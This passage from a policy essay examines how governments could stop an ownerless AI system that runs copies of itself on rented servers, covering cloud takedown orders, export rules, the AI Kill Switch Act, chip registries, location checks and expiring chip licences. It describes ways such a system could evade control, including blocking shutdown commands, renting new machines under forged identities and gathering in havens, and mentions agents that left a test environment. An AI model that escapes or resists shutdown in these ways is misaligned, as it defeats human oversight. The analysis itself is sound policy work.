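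That is not accurate enough to find a few copies among many lawful customers' jobs. Suppose a provider is running 100,000 jobs, and ten are copies of the wanted system. A test that is right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of the copies, but it would also wrongly flag about 5,000 other jobs. Finding the copies is also harder than the task the researchers studied, because lawful customers may be running the same model. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme to detect the training of very large models on tens of thousands of chips, and they recommend ignoring nearly everything smaller.

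### Following an order to the machine

Suppose the victim in Martin's libel case obtains a court order, and the digital mind is renting an ordinary cloud server. The social network's records show the network address the posts came from. A public register shows which cloud company holds that address, and the victim's lawyer sends the company the order, the address and the times of the posts. The company can carry out the order properly only if it has already collected the necessary information.

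| What the company does | What it must already know |
|---|---|
| Matches the address to an account | Which customer was using each address at each time |
| Finds the customer's other machines | Which accounts share an owner or a means of payment |
| Saves the contents of the machines as evidence | Where the customer's data is stored |
| Stops the machines and closes the accounts | Which machines serve other customers and must stay on |
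| Prevents the customer from returning | Who really controls the account |

A well-run company could finish the first four steps within hours. The last step depends on a know-your-customer check, since a customer who gave a false name can open another account the next day. Resellers add further delay, because a cloud company whose customer rents the server to somebody else knows only that customer and has to pass the order along. Three resellers in a chain, each taking three days, would use up nine of the ten days that enforcers had in the earlier calculation of takedown rates.

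The company may also dispute the order. In the United States, a federal injunction binds the defendant, the defendant's agents and anyone with notice of it who acts in concert with them, and a company that only rents out a server can argue that it is none of these. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court ruled that the review site Yelp did not have to obey an order to remove reviews that a trial court had found libellous, because a federal statute protects websites from liability for what their users post. Many companies would comply anyway, but courts could count on compliance more if a statute required it.

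A willing company can disable its models within hours of a government order. Anthropic received an order cutting foreign nationals off from its two newest models at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and disabled both models that night. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use the models and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

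The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the company did not try to separate its customers by nationality. Many requests reach a model through other companies' software, so Anthropic would also have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees and users. A company that can't tell which users an order covers may have to cut off many more people than the order requires.

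The Commerce Department probably relied on its power to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that such letters usually concern sales to particular foreign buyers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The Department had lifted the order by 1 July, still without explaining it, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

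### The remote access rule of November 2026

Export law has also become the main American means of requiring customer checks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 sought to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A different rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

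The Bureau wanted to stop companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies, barred from buying the most advanced chips, appeared to be free to rent time on them in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries grew to serve these companies.

Under the new rule, anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. American export rules measure a chip's computing power by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including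 China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a data centre's operator may need a licence after the chips arrive, even if it had no part in importing them, because the Bureau treats a change to restricted use as a new transfer. Operators that already serve restricted companies on this scale have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

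Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, with an exception for American-owned recipients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception.

According to the National Law Review (2026), the Bureau expects exporters to keep records of how each foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. The rule also covers access through a middleman and adds up capacity across *linked data centres*, which are separate sites that share resources and work as one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two buildings.

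An exporter cannot claim ignorance if the data centre refuses to answer. WilmerHale reads the rule to mean that the exporter is then presumed to know of a violation, while the National Law Review describes the refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. On either reading, a data centre that keeps no customer records may be unable to buy chips.

It is doubtful that Congress has authorised all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the movement of goods, software and technology. A data centre in Malaysia can rent out its chips without sending any of these to the customer, and for this reason the Bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover computing services. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly give it power over these services. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US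 Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House has passed the bill, but it has not become law.

The Bureau can reply that it is regulating the chips and their use, and it maintains that renting them to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. This argument is fairly convincing when an exporter is shipping new chips, but much less so when a foreign operator signs up a new customer to use chips that have been in place for years. The courts may not settle the question quickly, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review. A challenger would probably have to show that the Bureau had clearly exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution.

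A company training a large model would easily exceed the threshold, but anyone running a single copy would fall far below it. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 TPP, so the limit is about 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. An eight-chip server, which is enough to run the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, uses about 1% of the limit.

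Restricted companies could rent 94 such servers at one data centre, each with a complete copy of the model, without needing a licence. Copies at unlinked data centres would not count towards the same total. The rule would not cover the digital mind in the libel case at any size, since an AI system with no owner has no headquarters or parent company. Lowering the threshold to a single server would not change that, and would burden many universities and small companies. If a legislature extended it to customers of every nationality, the presumption against suppliers who cannot identify their customers would be more useful for finding single copies.

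### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would apply to companies that run the most advanced models. According to Anadolu Agency, these companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their own systems and use it when the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered them to. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

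The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also operates the system, offers it to outside users and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would update these definitions annually, so coverage could change considerably without another vote in Congress.

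An emergency order would require a "covered incident". An AI system would cause one if it interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hid its abilities or actions from a monitoring system. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of economic damage would also count, as would a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last category is very broad, because ordinary software faults often make a system do something unintended and the bill sets no threshold for how serious the departure must be.

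The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary could order a company to slow the system down, remove one of its abilities, suspend it or shut it down. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Because the weights would be preserved, even a complete shutdown under the bill would be reversible, like the off-switch that Alexander and Simon discuss.

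A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days of the request, it would be treated as denied. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million for other violations. At the maximum rate, a company that earns $500 million a year from the system would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days.

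The sponsors argue that no current law requires developers of powerful AI systems to be able to stop them. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, and says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Supporters also hope that reliable controls will make customers more willing to use AI for important work.

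Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, disagrees on almost every point. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. Foreign developers might gain an advantage because American law would not bind them. He also thinks a government switch over any communications technology would be extremely dangerous if officials abused it.

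His doubt about speed applies more to detecting an incident than to stopping it. Anthropic disabled two models within hours of receiving a letter, but OpenAI took more than a week to detect what its agents were doing at Hugging Face. The bill would do little to speed up detection, because its 15-day reporting deadline would start only when a company became aware of an incident.

The fear of abuse is reasonable, since the June order came with no public explanation. But the government issued that order under existing law, and the bill would at least define the grounds for an order, require a report to Congress and let a court review the order. The bill does not prevent officials from using export law to avoid these safeguards, which weakens them.

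Lieu's office presents the bill partly as a response to the OpenAI incident, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the breach began inside a test. That exclusion may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. A clearer gap is that the bill covers systems offered to outside users, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, may do better here. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

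The Kill Switch Act would do little about a copy that its developer no longer runs. Someone running a stolen or published model on a rented server would have far less than $500 million in revenue, so the Secretary could not send them an order. The developer might still be covered because of the copies on its own machines, but it could not switch off the others. Taken literally, the duty to keep the ability to shut a system down might even prevent covered companies from publishing weights, since nobody can recall weights once they are out. The bill does not settle this and only requires the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make weights available.

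The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office on 3 January 2027, when it will otherwise lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, also supports a kill-switch requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says there are openings for bipartisan bills in 2027, but that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

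### Shutdown powers in Europe and China

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

European companies would probably have to report an incident sooner than American companies would under Lieu's bill. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California already requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious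 injury.

The United Kingdom has no statute on advanced AI and no specific power to shut down a model. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make payment companies and internet providers withdraw their services from a website that breaks the Online Safety Act 2023, but that Act covers only certain online services. In a severe emergency, ministers could make regulations lasting up to 30 days under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but the government did not use this power even for the COVID-19 pandemic.

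Chinese regulators collect more information in advance. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment, and the authorities can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. Zhang and colleagues also describe emergency guidelines from September 2025, which sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. However, they find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. The register would help officials find the company behind a public service, but it would not list an AI system that had copied itself to rented machines.

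### Machines on a permissionless market

A permissionless market for computing power may have thousands of suppliers, but each is a legal person whom some court can fine or jail. Enforcers still have to find the suppliers first, and the suppliers have to be able to tell which program to stop.

Finding the people who rent out machines may be easier than the libel case suggests, because they have to advertise. On Akash, the network in Martin's example, providers publish an address where customers can reach their machines, and a public ledger records which account is renting from which provider. Investigators who had linked a digital mind to its account could look up which providers it was paying. Each provider's address would usually lead them to an internet company that knows the provider's name. But providers can hide behind a relay, a digital mind can use a new account for every rental,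 and another network could keep its rentals secret.

The program is harder to recognise if the order names only a model. An operator can compare the weights on the machine with a published file, but changing a single number defeats an exact comparison. Even an exact match would do little to identify the program, because many lawful customers might be running the same model. Instructions, memories and a private key distinguish one digital mind from another, but a sealed processor can hide all of these from the operator. An order that names a particular rental avoids most of this difficulty, because the operator knows which program belongs to which rental and can stop it without looking inside.

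A modest law could require node operators to end a named rental within, say, a day of receiving an order. The EU's Digital Services Act works similarly for hosting companies. They are not liable for illegal content if they act promptly once they know about it, and governments may not require them to monitor everything they host. Such a law would cost operators very little and raise the takedown rate, but the digital mind could rent another machine minutes later.

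Customer checks would make new rentals slower and more expensive. A $10 check, for example, would cost as much as renting a chip for five hours at $2 an hour. A large cloud company can spread that cost over years of business with the same customer, but a node operator may serve a customer for only one afternoon. The market could check each customer once and issue a credential that every operator accepted. But it would then no longer be permissionless, and some operators would probably move to a network without checks or to a country that did not require them.

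An AI system without an owner could not truthfully say who controlled it, so to rent computing power it would need forged documents or a person willing to lend their name. Criminals already find people to lend them bank accounts, so identity checks would make renting more expensive and riskier for such a system but would not prevent it. If Delaware enacts its bill on AI-run companies, some AI agents might pass the checks lawfully.

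The burden would be more reasonable if checks applied only to people renting out machines large enough for a powerful model. An operator with a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars can afford to ask for a customer's name, and a student renting out a gaming computer could be exempt. But exempt machines would soon be able to run powerful models too. If the memory needed for a given ability halves every fifteen months, as in the earlier estimate, a threshold of 500 GB would have to fall to about 31 GB within five years to keep covering the same ability, and the best gaming graphics cards already have 32 GB.

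## Can the supply of chips, or the chips themselves, be used to enforce the law?

Cloud companies and node operators depend on suppliers for their chips. Even when a government cannot identify the person running a machine, the processor's manufacturer may know who bought it. Chips are easier to govern than weights because nobody can copy a chip over the internet. Chips are shipped as freight, with invoices and customs declarations, and inspectors can count them. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

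| Stage | Main companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Manufacture of the processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | TSMC over 90% of the most advanced chips in 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all between them, with SK Hynix at about 60% in mid-2025 |
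| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (all United States) | Nvidia about 60% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026 |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE | Spread over many companies |
| Distribution | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics | Three large distributors, then many small resellers |

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML sells the type that uses extreme ultraviolet light. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that holds a running model's weights.

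The companies near the top of the table determine how many chips exist and what features they have, but ASML, for example, does not know who is renting time on a processor in Malaysia. The companies near the bottom are more likely to know, but there are far more of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders or distributors, who supply a scattered network of resellers. American export law does not hold Nvidia responsible for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

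Cutting off the supply is also slow, because an export ban stops only future purchases and a digital mind can run on a machine that somebody already owns. To act against machines in use, a government could keep a registry of who owns each chip, verify where each chip is, or require a licence before a chip may run, though only the licence would give it direct power over the machine.

### Recording who owns each chip

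*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the starting point: once a chip had left the country, there was no way to know its location or its owner. A registry would deal with ownership. It could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number and a secret key that identifies it, and reports the serial number and the first buyer to the registry.
2. Anyone who resells the chip reports the new owner, who confirms that it has arrived.
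3. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips.
4. If a chip is missing, investigators start with its last recorded owner.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheap way to carry out the third step. The Bureau of Industry and Security would ask an owner to send particular chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, too little time to bring them back from another country. A small sample is enough to catch a large diversion. If a company has secretly sold 10% of its chips, the chance that it still has all of 22 randomly chosen chips is 0.9 to the 22nd power, or about 10%, so the Bureau would catch the company about nine times out of ten.

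Inspectors who visit in person can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a data centre with non-working replica servers that carried copied serial-number stickers, and one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. For more certainty, inspectors could use the chips' secret keys, rather than stickers, to verify the identity of a sample.

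The Bureau has too few staff to do much of this itself. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give the agency $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They propose that accredited private auditors do much of the work.

In the libel case, a registry would mainly give the court a list of people to contact. If it covered ten million chips, in servers of eight, it would list 1.25 million servers. Any of them could hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, and the registry would not show which one the digital mind was renting. The registry becomes useful once investigators have another clue, such as a data centre's address, because they can then look up who owns the machines there and check whether any are missing from the declared total. A government could also use it to notify every owner of a large machine at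 once in an emergency.

### Checking where a chip is

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track chips because its signals do not reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. It depends on *attestation*, a feature of modern AI chips that lets them prove their identity with a secret key stored in the hardware. A check has five steps:

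1. A trusted computer at a known location, called a *landmark server*, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
5. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

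A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the nearest part of China is almost 1,900 km away. A round trip of that distance would take about 19 ms, so a 10 ms reply shows that the chip is not in China.

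The reply time sets only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Busy networks and winding cables slow the reply, so a chip in the next building might also take 10 ms. An honest owner may fail the test because of a poor connection, and a smuggler who fails may use the same excuse. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within the distance limit for each one.

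The test is harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.5 ms to rule out a chip being in China. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, gives the method's accuracy as about 50 miles. A single server would need a reply within 0.8 ms to achieve that, so this accuracy is realistic only where landmark servers are close to the data centres.

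The costs are small for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the necessary change to the chips' firmware (built-in software) would cost under $1 million, and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server estimate covers 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

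A smuggler could cheat in several ways. A private, direct cable can make a chip seem closer than it is if the regulator has assumed that signals take a roundabout route. The 1,000 km limit avoids this mistake because it is based on the highest speed possible in fibre, but radio signals travel through air 50% faster, so the limit would be about 1,500 km for a smuggler with a radio link. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a small device in Malaysia to reply while the chip worked in China. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, answers that the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

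The simplest evasion is to leave the chip disconnected. A chip in a crate or on a closed network cannot reply, so regulators would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate. That works for a company that has promised to keep its chips online, but less well for military and other secure sites that never connect theirs.

### Deciding whether a chip may run

Neither a registry nor a location check can stop a machine. One way to do that is *geofencing*, in which a chip slows down or stops when it is outside an approved area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that would determine its own location and restrict itself accordingly. Geofencing is of little use against a system that is breaking the law inside the approved area. To stop such a system, an authority would need either a command that disables the chip or a licence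 that expires.

A disabling command is simple. The authority signs a message with its secret key, and the chip checks the signature and shuts down. But the command works only if it reaches the chip, so an owner can keep the chip running by unplugging the network cable or blocking messages from the authority. An AI system that controls its machine's connection could do the same.

An expiring licence works the other way round:

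1. The manufacturer builds a protected component into the chip that can recognise the licensing authority's signature.
2. The authority issues a short signed file that names the chip and permits a fixed period of use or a fixed amount of calculation.
3. The protected component checks the file and lets the chip run at full speed.
4. Before the licence runs out, the owner asks for another, and the authority checks the registry, the chip's location and any court orders.
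5. If the authority refuses, the chip slows down or stops when the old licence expires.

If a chip stops unless it receives a new licence, blocking messages to it hurts only the owner. This method also works on a sealed processor, since nobody has to see what the chip is doing.

The disadvantage of expiring licences is delay. If licences last 30 days and a court order arrives at a random point in that period, the chip will run for another 15 days on average. In the earlier calculation, enforcers had to stop the average copy within ten days of its launch, so 30-day licences would be too slow on their own. Seven-day licences would cut the average wait to three and a half days, but a week-long fault at the licensing authority would then stop every licensed chip in the world. An authority could combine long licences with a disabling command, and rely on expiry only against owners who blocked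 the command.

Existing chips probably could not enforce a licence reliably, because a determined owner could reinstall older firmware that does not check for one. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, seem to have protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that this protection is likely not secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

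### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

The United States is close to requiring location checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea. The Senate then added it and two other bills to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

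None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the final defence bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. Congress still had to pass the whole bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The companion bills would restrict the supply of chips and the equipment to make them. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more say over changes to the export rules and limit remote access by Chinese companies. The Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which would affect ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. A late change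 would let these companies keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

The Chip Security Act lets companies choose how to verify a chip's location. Infobae lists inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip itself, and cites MIT Technology Review as saying that the signal is the hardest to evade. Letting companies choose weakens the Act considerably, because a sworn statement from a reseller who plans to disappear provides little assurance.

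Nvidia has become more willing to track its chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, recalls that Nvidia's representatives were telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

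On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes these companies as specialists in AI computing. Nvidia will let the Commerce Department audit the results and will visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia had been under pressure from a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore suspected of smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

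Fleet Intelligence is a program the customer installs on each server. It collects measurements such as temperature and power use, and sends Nvidia signed evidence of which chip is present. The delay in the chip's messages to Nvidia's servers indicates which country the chip is in, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The program can read data but cannot change how the chip operates. Nvidia says the signed evidence works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100 and other chips of its generation.

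The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Someone with smuggled chips would not install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing to install the tool, although it could presumably stop selling to customers who refuse.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Can it locate a chip? | Can it stop a chip? |
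|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | In use, and soon compulsory for some foreign cloud companies | Yes, if the customer has installed it | No |
| Chip Security Act | Part of the defence bill, not yet law | Yes, by signal, inspection or sworn statement | No |
| AI Overwatch Act | Part of the defence bill, not yet law | No | No, it blocks sales |
| Match Act | Part of the defence bill, not yet law | No | No, it limits chipmaking equipment |
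| Foster's licensing proposal | Planned for 2027 | Only if a location check is a condition of the licence | Yes |

Only Foster's proposal could be used to turn off a chip. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted regulators to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, but the Chip Security Act does not give them that power. He now plans a stricter bill that would require advanced processors to verify their licences before going online.

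### The argument over kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because a single flaw in it could affect every machine that used the chips. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as data centres. The company's main precedent is the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law.

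The Center for AI Safety replies that the Chip Security Act does not require any of this. The bill's text rules out interpreting it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, and a location check does not reveal what the chip is calculating. This is a good defence of location checks, and Nvidia has in effect accepted it by making its own tool compulsory. But it does not help Foster's licensing plan, because it depends on the Act being unable to stop a chip.

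The law could limit a licensing scheme to large data-centre chips, which would leave scanners and radar unaffected. The harder problem is that somebody might seize control of the scheme. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that location checks create no real new opening for attackers, but that a power to shut chips down could. The body that holds this power might also use it on its own. Sharing control between several parties would reduce that risk, but an outsider might still find a way in.

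The damage a thief could do with the authority's signing key depends on how the chips are designed. If they obey a disabling command, the thief could switch them all off within minutes. If they instead need licences that expire, the thief could issue false licences to keep unlawful machines running, but could not stop a chip whose licence was still valid. To cause a shutdown, the thief would have to prevent the authority from renewing licences until they ran out, which gives the authority days or weeks to recover. Expiry is therefore the safer design, though it makes the renewal service a target for sabotage.

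Foreign buyers have a separate reason to object to a licensing scheme run from Washington. A hospital in Brazil would need an American agency's permission to keep its computers running, which the agency might withdraw during a trade dispute. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. According to Heise's *Nvidia's response to China*, the Cyberspace Administration of China accused the company of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its products, which Nvidia denied. The complaint shows how a customer abroad could react to such a scheme, although the Chinese government had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips.

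Supporters of location checks say that verification makes exports easier, because it lets the United States sell safely to countries it only partly trusts. This argument is plausible for checks that leave the buyer in control of the machine, but much less persuasive for licences, which some buyers would probably accept a slower Chinese chip to avoid.

### Smuggled, old and Chinese chips

Any scheme would also miss chips outside it. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Transformer reports a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer, says that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips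 to as many as 10,000.

Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae. This may be a fair comparison if the worry is China's ability to train advanced models, but it is less reassuring if the worry is single AI systems. At eight chips to a server, 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 servers, each able to run a complete copy of a trillion-parameter model.

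Older chips are a longer-lasting gap. If licensing applied only to chips made from 2029, earlier chips would keep working without a licence. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, replaced only about 0.45% of its 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips a year, as Avellar and Grunewald report. If that rate held, over 95% of a batch would still work after ten years. Most owners replace their chips sooner because new ones do more work for the same electricity, but they often sell the old ones. The unlicensed chips would soon be a small share of the world's computing power. That would limit their use for training the largest models, but a digital mind that needs only one server could still run on them.

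Chinese chips would be outside an American scheme. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, was still far behind in quality and production when Transformer compared the companies in 2025, but China reportedly planned to triple its output of AI chips the following year. Running a single model does not require the best chips. Five of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with 128 GB of memory each, have the same 640 GB as the eight-chip server in the earlier example. The Match Act might slow the growth of the Chinese supply by making manufacturing equipment harder to get, but it would not affect chips already made.

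### Smuggling controls against a single AI system

The Chip Security Act would do almost nothing for the victim in the libel case, even if every company obeyed it. A location check can detect chips that a smuggler has moved to a place where they are not supposed to be. But it would find nothing wrong in this case, because the digital mind rents its chips from their lawful owner, in the data centre where the registry lists them.

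Chip controls could do more about havens. A haven can run only as many copies as its chips allow, a limit the earlier calculation left out when it let the number of copies double every week. A haven with 2,000 suitable chips could run 250 copies of a model that needs eight, and a single copy that doubled every week would reach that number in about eight weeks. If smugglers brought in another 20,000 chips, the haven could run 2,750 copies. Export controls and location checks can keep the limit low if governments apply them before the haven fills up, but they cannot remove copies already running there.

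Chip licences might be used to enforce the law. A foreign authority could refuse to renew the licences of an operator who ignored court orders, and the operator's own government could not overrule it. The digital mind might escape by renting another machine before the licence expired, but the operator would still lose the use of the server, which is worth far more to its owner than one customer's rent. The authority could also renew licences only for operators who carried out know-your-customer checks, which would extend those checks to countries that do not require them.

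Refusing a licence would be a very heavy penalty for a small offence, since it also stops every lawful program on the server. Licensing would also fail to cover a model on a home computer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act explicitly excluded consumer hardware. To cover that hardware, a licensing authority would have to require millions of people to renew their permission to use graphics cards they had already bought.

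## Can an AI system be cut off from the network?

Without a network connection, a digital mind cannot publish anything, receive money or rent another server, even if it has a machine to run on. Network operators can cut the connection without entering the building or knowing what the machine is running, so they are useful when the machine's owner is unknown or refuses to help.

Suppose that the digital mind runs a website and somebody visits it:

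1. The visitor's computer looks up the site's *domain name*, such as example.org, in a worldwide directory called the domain name system. The directory returns an *IP address*, the number that identifies the machine's connection.
2. The computer divides its request into small packets, marks each one with the address and sends them to the visitor's internet provider.
3. The provider looks up a route. Networks learn routes by telling their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach, under a shared set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol.
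4. Each network passes the packets to a neighbour until they reach the network that serves the machine.

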